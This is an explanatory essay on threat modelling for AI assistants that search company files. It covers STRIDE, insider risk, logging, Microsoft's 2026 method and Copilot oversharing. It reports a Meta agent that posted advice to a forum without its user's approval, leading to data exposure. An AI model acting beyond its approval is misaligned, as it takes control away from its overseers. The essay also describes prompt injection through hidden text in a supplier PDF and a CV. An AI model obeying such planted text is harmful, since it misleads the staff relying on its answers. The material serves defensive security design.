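# Threat models for AI deployments that include authorised users, outputs, logs and human workflows

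## What a threat model is and what a narrow one leaves out

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what the people in charge will do about it. Software engineers usually build one during design, when a flaw costs less to fix than it would in a running product. Security staff now also build threat models for AI systems, such as assistants that answer employees' questions from company files. Many security plans for these systems cover only outside attackers, encryption and access to stored data. But harm can also come from people with legitimate access, the text the AI produces, the records it leaves and staff who act on its answers.

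The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the system is, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the work was good enough. Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, says in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) that these questions organise most modern work in the field.

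Suppose a purchasing clerk asks the company's assistant whether the company can still cancel its contract with a supplier without paying a fee. The assistant consists of a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and ordinary software around it. Before the model answers, the software fetches passages from the company's documents and adds them to the model's input, a step engineers call retrieval.

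### The four steps

The work starts with a drawing, usually a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists its four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the program, in this case the clerk. Processes, such as the search software and the language model, do something with data. Data stores, such as the contract folder or the log in which the assistant's software records each exchange, hold data. Data flows are the arrows between all of these. The analyst draws a dashed line, called a trust boundary, across any arrow where data or commands pass between parties with different rights. There is one between the clerk and the assistant because the assistant's software can do things on the company's servers that the clerk cannot.

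The analyst also lists the assets, meaning anything the threat model is meant to protect. These include the contract text and the clerk's password. The correctness of the answer is also an asset, but the analyst may forget to list it.

Harm to an asset traditionally falls under confidentiality, integrity or availability. US federal agencies take these headings from *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people with a right to it. Integrity means that nobody improperly modifies or destroys it. Availability means that people can get and use it.

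To find out what can go wrong, analysts commonly work through a checklist called STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, set out for Microsoft's product teams. Microsoft had at one time asked its developers simply to brainstorm, and found that some structure worked a lot better, according to Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*. The chart pairs each of the six threats with the property it breaks. Three of these are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The others are authentication (people and programs are who they claim to be), non-repudiation (they cannot credibly deny what they did) and authorisation (they do only what they have the right to do). For the clerk's assistant the six might look like this:

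| Threat | Property it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger signs in with a stolen password and questions the assistant as the finance director. |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes the price list from which the assistant takes its answers. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies having asked for a cancellation letter, and no log exists to settle it. |
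| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The assistant quotes a salary file to someone with no right to open it. |
| Denial of service | Availability | A script floods the assistant with enormous prompts and staff get no answers. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user gets the assistant to run a command reserved for administrators. |

The analyst takes the diagram element by element and asks which of the six apply. A data store, for instance, invites information disclosure.

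Each threat then needs a response. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) lists access control policies and encryption as the standard responses to information disclosure. A team may also choose to accept a threat. Kohnfelder and Garg considered this reasonable for many denial-of-service attacks, provided the team identified each case and gave its reasons.

The last step is to check the result for missed threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an evaluation of STRIDE which concluded that analysts using it tend to miss threats. Anything left out of the system diagram is also hard to spot by looking at the diagram. They cite another study in which written descriptions of the system and its threats sometimes helped people judge the completeness of an analysis better than the diagram did.

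### What the narrow version stops

A narrow threat model considers only outside attackers, encryption and access to stored data. Defences based on it still stop many attacks. If an intruder taps the connection between the clerk's laptop and the server, or steals a disk, encryption makes the data unreadable as long as the keys stay safe. Kohnfelder and Garg list both among the ways that data leaks. Authentication keeps out strangers who lack the clerk's credentials. Database permissions stop users from opening files they haven't been given access to, which is one of the standard examples of disclosure in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*. These permissions keep the clerk out of the payroll folder, and they also keep payroll data out of the assistant's answers if it searches with only the clerk's rights.

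Conventional IT security still matters when a system includes a language model. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems are still IT systems at the core, so an attacker can still flood the server or intercept the traffic. A broader threat model also depends on conventional security controls. One of its main tools is least privilege, the principle that users, and processes acting on their behalf, should have only the access that their assigned tasks require (NIST, *least privilege*). A company cannot apply this principle unless it can tell its users apart and set permissions.

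Threat definitions based on authorisation can miss misuse by authorised users. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* defines information disclosure as "Seeing data without permission" and tampering as "Changing data without authorization". An employee who misuses a file that the settings allow them to open has done neither. A narrow threat model can also miss false answers. If the assistant misstates a contract's cancellation terms, it hasn't revealed a secret, interrupted the service or changed the contract. An analyst could stretch "integrity" to cover the false answer, but NIST defines integrity in terms of improper modification or destruction of information, and neither has happened in this case.

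Kohnfelder and Garg understood threats more broadly than many later users of their checklist. They define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system's resources. Under the heading "Beyond the basic threats", they discuss administrators who misuse their privileges or turn rogue, and trusted software that violates a user's privacy. They called privilege misuse very common and noted that the harm is more often unintentional than deliberate. They treated these threats separately because software alone could not fully deal with them, and customers also needed policies and procedures. That division made sense for teams shipping products to customers, but it makes much less sense for a company that deploys an assistant to its own staff, because that company writes the policies and procedures itself.

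### One question, from the clerk to the cancelled contract

If every control in the narrow plan works as designed, the clerk's connection is encrypted, the clerk has signed in properly, and each folder has exactly the permissions that the IT department gave it.

**The user.** The clerk is an insider, so the usual term for the danger here is insider risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, which covers any insider who uses authorised access in a way that harms US security, whether "wittingly or unwittingly". A version in NIST's *insider threat* also covers harm to organisations and individuals, so an ordinary company can use it. The definition requires authorised access and harm, but not bad intent. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency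 (CISA), includes careless and accidental insiders as well as malicious ones, and gives the example of someone who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. The clerk might be about to take a job with the supplier and be using the assistant to collect contract terms, or might just be in a hurry.

**The prompt.** The hurried clerk pastes a rival supplier's confidential offer into the question for context. A copy of the offer is now outside the folder whose permissions protected it. What the security field calls sensitive information disclosure typically starts with accidents like this. It is the second-ranked risk on the August 2026 list from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

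**Retrieval.** The search software returns the contract, along with a lawyer's memo about a dispute with the supplier. The memo is in a folder that somebody opened to the whole company and forgot to restrict again. The permissions allow this access, so it triggers no alert. The company also cannot rely on the language model to withhold the memo's contents. NIST (2025) warns that a user can often extract database rows or PDF text in full just by asking, even where the designer meant the model only to summarise them. It is therefore safest to assume that the user can see anything retrieval adds to the input.

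Retrieval can also bring in instructions. Suppose the supplier once emailed a PDF containing white text on a white background that instructs any AI system to report that the cancellation period has expired. This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in its input as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text. The supplier's PDF is an example of indirect prompt injection, where the attacker has no access to the assistant and plants the text in something it will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the similar example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application.

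**The language model.** The comparison with SQL injection in David C's title explains why the problem persists. SQL is a language for querying databases, and attackers used to type SQL commands into web forms and have the database run them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets a user's text as a command. A language model can't provide that guarantee, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and that text includes both the company's instructions and the supplier's hidden line. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training the model to give priority to the instructions or by marking which passages are data. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, and OWASP's 2026 advice is still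 to design the surrounding system on the assumption that the boundary between instructions and data will fail.

An analyst using STRIDE would probably have caught the supplier's PDF as elevation of privilege, since the supplier gains an influence over the assistant that the company never granted. But the analyst would miss it if the diagram showed a single box labelled "company documents" on the trusted side of the trust boundary, because nobody would then ask who wrote the PDF.

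A language model's answer may be wrong even when the document contains no hidden text. The model may quote a clause that the contract does not contain, or give the notice period from an expired version. OWASP (2026) based its list partly on thousands of real incidents, and the incident record differs sharply from practitioners' votes. Practitioners put prompt injection first and misinformation seventh. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, by recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would miss the top ten and misinformation would be among the leading threats. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but a count of public incidents cannot confirm it, and such counts are only a rough guide to frequency. Still, a threat model that includes only attackers leaves out misinformation, one of the most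 commonly recorded failures.

The assistant's software stores the prompt, the retrieved passages and the answer in a log. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, and without a record the company could not settle a later dispute over who asked for what. But the log also puts a second copy of the rival's offer and the lawyer's memo in a new place. System administrators or an outside vendor may be able to open it, and the permissions on the original folders do not restrict what they can read there. Encrypting the log does not keep these readers out, because they have valid access to it.

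**The person who acts.** The clerk reads the assistant's answer that cancellation is free and sends the notice, so the company owes the fee. The loss happens in an email to a supplier, outside any database. Requiring a manager to approve such notices prevents the loss only if the manager reads the contract instead of rereading the assistant's answer. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want threat models to record where flawed output can travel, who is responsible for checking or acting on it, and where relying on it too much becomes dangerous. The ordinary diagram can include this information. Ditz and colleagues draw human overseers as a process with its own arrows and trust boundaries.

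Some companies will replace the clerk in this last step with an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as an email account or a payment system, as well as producing text. The agent would send the notice itself, using access that the company had granted it. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such a system meets both conditions for insider risk, although most official definitions cover only "a person". Least privilege then has to apply to the agent as strictly as to any employee, and the agent's rights may have to change from one moment to the next. David C relays a rule that while a language model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, an agent processing the supplier's PDF could not send a contract notice, whatever instructions the hidden line contained.

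## Microsoft's 2026 method, applied to a staff assistant

In February 2026 Microsoft, for which Kohnfelder and Garg wrote STRIDE, published a threat modelling method for AI systems. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes the method, which covers wrong answers and careless users as well as attackers. Earlier that month Microsoft had given a reason for widening the scope: AI risks often begin in a business process or in the design of what users see, and security teams traditionally left both to business-risk experts or usability teams.

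An illustrative company with 2,000 employees has an assistant that answers staff questions from personnel documents. All employees can ask about the staff handbook and their own files, which hold contracts, salaries, leave records and doctors' notes. Human resources (HR) advisers can search everyone's files and use the assistant to draft replies to harder questions, such as those about dismissal. An adviser has to approve each draft before it goes out. Recruiters wanted summaries of job applications, so applicants' CVs are in the same document store.

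### Assets and limits

Microsoft wants teams to list what they are protecting before they think about attacks. Its list of common assets includes sensitive data, users' safety, their trust in the system, and the integrity of instructions, agents' actions and the effects of those actions. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and that failures there do the most lasting damage. It gives no figures for this, but the claim is plausible for a staff assistant. An employee who is told she has 26 weeks of parental leave when she has 18 will arrange childcare around the wrong number. Staff who stop believing that their questions are private will stop asking about harassment.

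After listing its assets, the company can decide what the assistant should never do. It might decide that the assistant must never change a personnel record, tell anyone they have lost their job, or show one employee's health information to a colleague outside HR. Prompt injection can override limits written into the model's instructions, so it is better to enforce them in ordinary software where possible. For example, a prompt cannot make the assistant change a personnel record if none of the assistant's accounts can write to those records.

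The limit on health information is harder to enforce because HR advisers need the doctors' notes for their work. When a team cannot defend a feature without unacceptable harm, Microsoft advises rethinking the feature. The company could leave doctors' notes out of the assistant's search and have advisers open them by hand.

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), makes a more formal case for starting with assets. A team working from a catalogue of attacks has to go back through the whole product for each new attack, so the paper proposes analysing the product once. The team sorts its AI assets into eight types: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, the model's parameters, its hyperparameters (settings for its design, data and training), and the criteria and results of validation and monitoring. For each asset, the team records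 which of nine capabilities an adversary could have: four degrees of reading, four degrees of writing, and the ability to withhold the asset from its users. A separate library lists known attacks and the minimum capabilities each requires. For each new attack, the team checks its requirements against the record, and the attack is in scope if the record meets all of them.

This scale distinguishes capabilities that the terms "confidentiality" and "integrity" group together. An adversary who can "contribute" to an asset can add to it without being able to read it, which is all that prompt injection requires. Every job applicant can do this to the staff assistant, because their CV enters the model's input when a recruiter asks for a summary. An adversary who can "indirectly inspect" an asset can infer something about it from what they can observe. For example, an employee might ask about two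 colleagues' disciplinary records, and the assistant might reply that it cannot discuss the first and that the second does not exist. The employee can then infer that the first colleague has a record.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues try their method on a company retrieval system much like this one. They list its generated responses as an asset that "must maintain accuracy and safety". But their scale covers only adversaries' capabilities, so the method does not account for an answer that is wrong without anyone having interfered.

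### The system as it runs, and the people who use it

The next step is to model the system as it actually operates, which may differ from the design documents. The team finds out how the software assembles each prompt, what outside data comes in, which tools the system can call, and where a person must approve something and what enforces that. Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary, and says many teams see more failures in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries.

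The staff assistant's design document might say that the assistant respects file permissions, but its search index may hold copies of the files with last night's permissions. A manager who changed departments this morning can then still get answers about the old team until tomorrow. The permissions themselves may also be wrong, a problem known as oversharing that is familiar from Microsoft 365 Copilot. If the software keeps earlier turns of a conversation in the prompt, an adviser who asks about one employee's illness and then drafts a letter to another may find a detail of the illness in the letter. The rule that an adviser must approve each draft may exist only in a policy document, with nothing to stop someone from pasting an unapproved draft into an email.

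Then the team considers who might misuse the system. For deliberate misuse, Microsoft keeps the traditional questions about who the adversary is, what they want and how the system could help them. It adds three patterns of accidental misuse:

- **Overestimating the system.** An employee takes the assistant's answer as an official ruling by HR.
- **Unintended use.** A manager asks it to compare two people's files and recommend one for promotion, although the company built it to explain policies.
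- **Overreliance.** An adviser approves a draft containing a mistake. Microsoft says this typically happens because the system's design makes errors difficult to spot, so the remedy may be a better screen rather than a sterner warning to staff.

Microsoft prefers mitigations built into the system's architecture, since the model may misunderstand what people want. It recommends separating instructions from untrusted content, giving tools the least privilege they need, checking outputs before data leaves the system, and requiring human approval for risky or irreversible actions. The aim is to limit the damage from failures, since some will happen despite these measures. Microsoft contrasts this with traditional threat modelling, which it says assumes that teams can mitigate risks completely. That description is unfair to Microsoft's own earlier work, since Kohnfelder and Garg let teams accept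 some threats in 1999.

Since some failures will get through, the team also plans how to detect them and respond. If the assistant shows a doctor's note to the wrong person, the company needs to know which question, passage and permission led to the disclosure. It also needs to decide beforehand who can switch off the search and who will tell the employee whose note was shown.

### Impact, likelihood and what to fix first

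Risk managers have commonly ranked threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this fails for systems operating at massive scale, and it uses the two factors separately. It sets priorities by impact, so a severe failure needs attention however rare it is. It uses likelihood to help decide how to respond. People can deal with rare, severe failures through escalation and manual review, while frequent failures need automated controls.

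Consider a failure that occurs once per million interactions, in a service with an illustrative 5 million interactions a day:

5,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 5 failures a day

That is about 1,800 failures a year. If the interactions are independent, the chance of a day without a failure is about 0.7 percent. Dismissing this failure as "one in a million" would badly understate how often it happens.

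The arithmetic is a good argument against stating likelihood per interaction, but a weaker one against multiplying likelihood by impact. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) tells organisations to assess likelihood over a specific period, such as the next six months or year. If an event is almost certain within that period, they may consider its estimated frequency. An analyst who used frequency would enter five failures a day and get a large product. The guide also doesn't require multiplication, since it calls risk a function of impact and likelihood, and its general risk model specifies no formula for combining them.

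Scale also matters less to a company that deploys an assistant than to a firm that sells one to millions of people. If each of the 2,000 employees asks one question on each of 250 working days, the assistant answers 500,000 questions a year. The one-in-a-million failure then happens about once every two years on average. The chance of at least one in a given year is about 39 percent, which is still too high to ignore if the failure is severe.

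If likelihood doesn't affect priority, a company has no way to choose between equally severe threats and may neglect small failures that add up. Suppose wrong answers about leave occur 20 times a working day and each wastes $50 of staff time, for a total of $250,000 a year. A leak of the whole personnel archive would cost $5 million, but the best guess is that it would happen once a century, which averages $50,000 a year. The leak ranks first by impact, while the wrong answers rank first by expected cost. It is hard to say which ranking is right, because the company might not survive the leak and nobody can reliably tell a once-a-century event from a once-a-decade one. If the leak happened once a decade, it would cost an average of $500,000 a year and come first on either ranking.

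*Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (Schneier, 2010) criticises the habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, because this replaces risk analysis with speculation. Microsoft does not go that far, since likelihood still affects what a team does about each threat. But controls have drawbacks, and Microsoft's companion page, *Complete AI threat modeling*, lists added complexity, slower responses and the work of logging, review and approval. A team could sensibly apply the rule by using impact to decide which threats require a written response. It could then use yearly frequency, along with the cost and drawbacks of each control, to help decide which threats to spend money on first.

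### Ten threats to the staff assistant

The table below is also illustrative. Some of its controls come from *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). For assistants that search private company documents, it recommends access control before retrieval, labels showing where text came from, isolation of contexts, and logging.

| Threat | Asset | Boundary | Control | The control has failed if... |
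|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside attacker** signs in with a stolen password and asks for the employee's home address | Personal data | Internet to company network | Second proof of identity at sign-in | a test account's password alone opens the assistant on an unknown device |
| **Outside attacker** hides an instruction in a CV | Integrity of the model's instructions | Applicant's document to model input | Software marks the CV as untrusted and supplies no other files with it | a hidden line in a dummy CV changes the summary or brings in another file |
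| **Curious employee** asks about a colleague's salary | Colleague's file | Employee to other people's files | Permission check before retrieval | a made-up phrase from a dummy colleague's file appears among the retrieved passages |
| **Curious employee** infers from a refusal that a disciplinary record exists | Existence of the record | Model output to employee | Same reply whether or not a record exists | replies about two dummy colleagues differ when only one has a record |
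| **Careless employee** pastes a colleague's doctor's note into a question | Health information | Employee's question to log | Filter that removes health details before storage | a search of the log finds any of 50 dummy notes that testers pasted in |
| **Administrator** adds dismissal letters to the handbook's search index by mistake | Confidential letters | Restricted folder to shared index | Second administrator approves index changes | one administrator alone can make a dummy folder searchable |
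| **Output** gives last year's parental leave rule | Correctness of the answer | Model output to employee's decision | Index holds only current policies, and answers quote the clause | any of 100 questions with known answers, 20 of them on changed rules, gets an old rule |
| **Log** lets a support contractor read questions about pregnancy or harassment | Privacy of questions | Log to support staff | Narrow access and deletion after 30 days | a contractor's account can open a dummy question, or anyone can find it on day 31 |
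| **Log** loses its record of an administrator's searches because the administrator deletes it | Evidence | Administrator to log | Storage that allows additions but no changes | an administrator's account can delete a test entry |
| **Reviewer** approves a wrong draft without checking the policy | Correctness of the official reply | Draft to employee | Approval screen shows the relevant clause, and two advisers approve dismissal letters | advisers approve more than an agreed share of drafts with planted errors |

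The salary test checks the retrieved passages because a user may be able to extract their contents even if the first answer leaves them out.

The log appears twice because it can fail as evidence or expose what it stores. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists missing or altered logs as a threat. According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, tables exposed at Meta included employees' full prompts, private conversations and performance data.

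Companies often rely on a reviewer without testing whether the reviewer catches anything. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of staff in security operations centres, most participants stressed the importance of checking a model's output before it takes effect. One described a rule requiring at least two people to approve a new response procedure before its release. The interviews are good evidence of what these professionals want, but they cannot show how many errors a second reader finds, which a company can measure by planting errors.

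*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests tracking two measures during normal use. One is how often high-impact actions go ahead without a recorded approval. The other is how long people take to cancel or reverse an action, since frequent quick reversals suggest that the automation often misfires. For the staff assistant, these would be the share of sensitive replies sent without an adviser's approval and the time until HR retracts a reply. The approval figure can mislead, because it would be zero even if an adviser approved every reply without reading it.

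Passing a test is also weak evidence about rare failures. If 100 representative questions produce no wrong answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take roughly 3 million questions without a failure. That is more than a company will run on its HR assistant, so for rare and severe failures it has to depend more on detection and on limits enforced in software.

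### Does a threat need an adversary?

Four of the ten rows involve only mistakes: the pasted doctor's note, the misplaced dismissal letters, the outdated leave rule and the unread draft. Some security specialists would remove them. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* links the question of what can go wrong to malicious actors successfully attacking a system, although it also describes a threat more loosely as an action that can cause harm. Microsoft's pages differ too. The February guidance covers accidents. The companion page counts correctness as an asset and names overreliance as a problem, but it tells teams to map misuse "based on adversarial intent".

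There is good reason to keep attacks and errors apart. Adversaries change their target, timing or method when they meet a safeguard, which NIST's risk guide calls "threat shifting", but a tired HR adviser who makes a mistake does not. The analyst therefore has to consider what an attacker could do, whereas for errors it makes more sense to measure how often they happen. Including errors could also leave the security team responsible for anything that might go wrong in the business, from a confusing handbook to poor staff training. The list would have no natural end, and people whose skill is thinking like an attacker would spend their time on usability.

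However, accidents have long been part of the standard definitions. NIST lists human error as a source of threats alongside hostile attacks, and notes that a server can go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Lecture slides from UNC Chapel Hill (2025) define a threat as circumstances that could cause harm, such as water rising behind a cracked wall, and reserve "attack" for deliberate actions. Increment's *An introduction to approachable threat modeling* has teams ask what could happen to a system "through bad luck" as well as what bad people could do to it.

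A strict adversary rule would exclude incidents like one at Meta. The Information reported in March 2026 that an engineer had used an in-house AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and that the agent had posted its advice on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the flawed advice, and unauthorised engineers could see sensitive data for over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, though a spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". The reports describe no attacker, but the exposure still seems to be a matter for the security team.

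The Meta exposure fits NIST's definition of a threat, while the wrong answer about parental leave does not. The definition allows accidental causes, but it covers only harm that comes about through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. NIST still uses that wording in newer publications. Including accidents in a threat model is therefore largely consistent with the standard definitions, but including false answers would require extending them.

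The best argument for that extension is that attacks and model errors call for some of the same controls. A false sentence in an HR draft may come from an instruction hidden in a document or from the model's own error, and the adviser reading it often cannot tell which. Quoting the source clause, keeping a log and testing the reviewer help in either case, so two teams with separate lists would duplicate much of their work.

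W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the organisation that develops web standards, suggests a way to limit what counts as a threat. It adopts the broadest definition but ties every threat to a component of a particular system that the team has diagrammed. Risk analysis has no such requirement, so people can assess the risks to a wedding without drawing a diagram of it. W3C wrote the guide for web specifications, but the rule also works well for a staff assistant. The outdated leave answer counts as a threat because it travels from the model to the employee along an arrow in the diagram. A leave policy that is too stingy to attract good staff would not count, even though it may cost the company more.

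A threat model can also include threats that the security team isn't responsible for fixing. W3C has a category for external threats, which are worth recording even though they have to be solved outside the specification. The staff assistant's team could record that two handbook chapters contradict each other and pass the problem to HR. The team could keep its own list manageable by including only threats for which someone can name a control and a test that the control might fail.

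How well this limit works depends on how complete the diagram is. W3C warns that models showing only technical components often miss human error and wrongdoing, and it tells teams to describe both the system's parts and the people it affects. If the diagram leaves out the HR adviser, the team has no component to which it can attach the unread draft.

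## Microsoft 365 Copilot and what employees are allowed to see

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and documents, and it had about 15 million paid seats by February 2026, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Copilot searches only what the employee asking already has permission to open, so it doesn't give anyone new access. But employees can use it to find files that a colleague shared too widely years ago, just by asking in plain language.

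### How Copilot finds its material

Suppose an employee asks Copilot to help write her goals for the next quarter. Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the service that gives Microsoft's programs access to a company's emails, chats and files. Microsoft calls this retrieval step grounding. After the language model replies, Copilot consults Graph again before showing her the answer. Encryption protects the data along the way, and the employee must pass the company's usual sign-in checks, so every control in a narrow threat model can be working.

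The search matches text by meaning as well as by keyword. Microsoft's software turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In Microsoft's example, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work also looks for words such as "elated" and "amazed". Similarly, a question about job security could bring up a file that mentions only "restructuring".

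The company-wide index covers text files on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and folders. Copilot returns a file from this index only if the employee has access to it. Files usually inherit the access settings of the site or folder they are in, so if somebody opened a site to the whole company in 2019, a document that a manager saves there today is usually open to the whole company too. Microsoft says one common cause of oversharing is giving access to a built-in group called "everyone except external users", which includes every employee, even those who join years later.

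Sharing a file through a link that works for the whole company has a smaller effect, because the file does not enter the company-wide index. It enters an employee's personal index only after that employee opens the link. An analyst therefore needs to know how people shared a file, as well as how many employees could open it.

### Browsing and asking

Copilot "does not elevate access", according to Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness*, but it makes existing access "far more visible and efficient". Microsoft's example is a SharePoint site that holds sensitive HR documents and is open to all staff. The site may go unnoticed while people have to navigate to it by hand, but Copilot brings up its contents when someone asks a related question.

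To find such a document by browsing, an employee has to suspect that it exists, guess where it is and open one folder after another. Keyword search made this easier long before Copilot, but the employee still had to think of the right word. Copilot may show her the document when she is asking about something else, so secrets can reach people who had no wish to see them as well as people determined to find them. This is also harder to detect, because asking for help with quarterly goals doesn't look suspicious the way opening hundreds of HR folders does.

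Suppose, for illustration, that all 2,000 employees of a company can open a redundancy plan, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of coming across it by browsing. The chance that at least one of them finds it in a given year is then about 18 percent. If Copilot raises each employee's chance to 1 in 100, about 20 people a year will find it. The permissions are the same in both cases, so a threat model that records only who can open what would not change when the company bought Copilot.

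*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), published in *Fortune* in December 2026, describes a comedy sketch about a fictional version of this leak by Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm. In the sketch, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. The real Copilot could do this only if Brenda had permission to open the file.

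The article offers little evidence about how often this happens in real companies. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it. He named none of them, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents. His explanation of the cause is more convincing. He says companies relied on the effort of searching to deter curious staff, and that effort is trivial for software. Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot. This is somewhat better evidence because Microsoft is admitting a problem with its own product, although it also sells tools for fixing it.

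### Facts that no single document states

Copilot can also reveal a secret even when every permission is set correctly. Suppose a company plans to close its Leeds office in March and lets only six directors see the plan. Other staff can open a property list showing that the Leeds lease ends on 31 March, a travel budget with nothing for Leeds from April, and a calendar with a week of "individual consultations" there in January. None of these documents mentions a closure, but an employee who asks what is happening in Leeds next year may get all three facts in one answer and can then easily guess that the office is closing.

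Permissions apply to individual documents, so the company has no setting that would block this combination. It also cannot check every combination in advance, since even 1,000 documents form about 166 million sets of three. A more practical approach is to start from the secret: the analyst lists the closure itself as an asset, identifies which open documents hint at it, and restricts one or two of them. This works for a handful of major secrets but not for everything a company would prefer to keep quiet.

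Weaker models gave some accidental protection against this. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) tested whether versions of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, could write queries for three small databases, including combined questions that needed data from more than one. A model trained on each database, but on no combined questions, got 98 to 100 percent of the single-database queries right and less than 2 percent of the combined ones. A version also trained on combined questions got at least 98 percent of those right. Current models are much better at joining facts from several documents, so companies should not count on this protection.

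### Is this ordinary access control?

Some people would say that none of this is specific to AI. If Brenda can open the restructuring plan, the company has set its permissions wrongly and should fix them. *SecureLLM* is a technical version of this position. For each "silo", or separately protected collection of data, its method trains a separate set of additional model weights on that data alone. When someone uses the system, it combines only the sets that the person's permissions allow. The resulting model has learned nothing from the other silos, so no prompt can extract anything from them.

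Alabdulkareem and colleagues argue that many of the security problems of language models are manageable by traditional means, provided that "only vetted actors have access". They expect those people to be trained and supervised, and they leave invented answers out of scope. They write that organisations without a suitable permission structure "never had meaningful security to begin with".

Brenda's case mostly supports them. The cause is a bad setting, the remedy is to fix it, and a nosy colleague could have found the file before Copilot arrived. But calling the earlier security meaningless goes too far, because in the illustrative company the effort of browsing kept the chance of any discovery at 18 percent a year. Even if nobody designed that protection, the company lost it when it deployed Copilot.

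The assumption about vetting also suits a military network better than an office. (One of the two lead authors was in the US Space Force.) A company vets its staff for their own jobs, and passing that vetting is little guide to whether they should see a redundancy plan.

The Leeds case is harder for this position because no setting is wrong. *SecureLLM* is meant to answer union questions for anyone with access to both silos, so it would help the employee work out that the office is closing. Permissions also don't account for why someone wants the data. An HR adviser may need doctors' notes to arrange sick leave. If the adviser asks Copilot which of two candidates for promotion has been ill more often, the permission check will allow the request. Access control is still the right place to start, since it prevents the simplest leaks and the other controls work better when permissions are accurate.

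### What each control catches

A company can check permissions before retrieval, filter answers after the model has written them, limit what the assistant may use certain data for, or review the permissions themselves. The table applies these controls to the cases above and to a simple attempt to see a colleague's pay.

| Case | Permission check before retrieval | Filter after generation | Purpose limit | Permission review |
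|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee asks about a pay file that only HR can open | Stops it | Has nothing left to catch | Adds little | Keeps the setting correct |
| Brenda gets the restructuring plan | Misses it | Stops it if the filter recognises the plan as secret | Stops it if help with goals cannot draw on HR sites | Stops it if the review comes first |
| Employee works out that Leeds is closing | Misses it | Probably misses it, since no single fact is secret | Misses it if the employee's job involves Leeds | Misses it |
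| HR adviser compares candidates' illnesses | Misses it | Cannot easily tell it from a proper request | Stops it if the promotion tool cannot search doctors' notes | Misses it |

Checks before retrieval stop the model from receiving anything the employee cannot open, so it cannot reveal that material. A filter on the finished answer is less reliable because the model has already read the secret and may paraphrase it. The filter also has to account for who is asking, since a salary figure may be fine for an HR adviser to see but not for a colleague. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers can get past filters by changing the formatting or the language. However, a filter might catch secrets that a developer has written into the assistant's standing instructions, which checks before retrieval do not protect.

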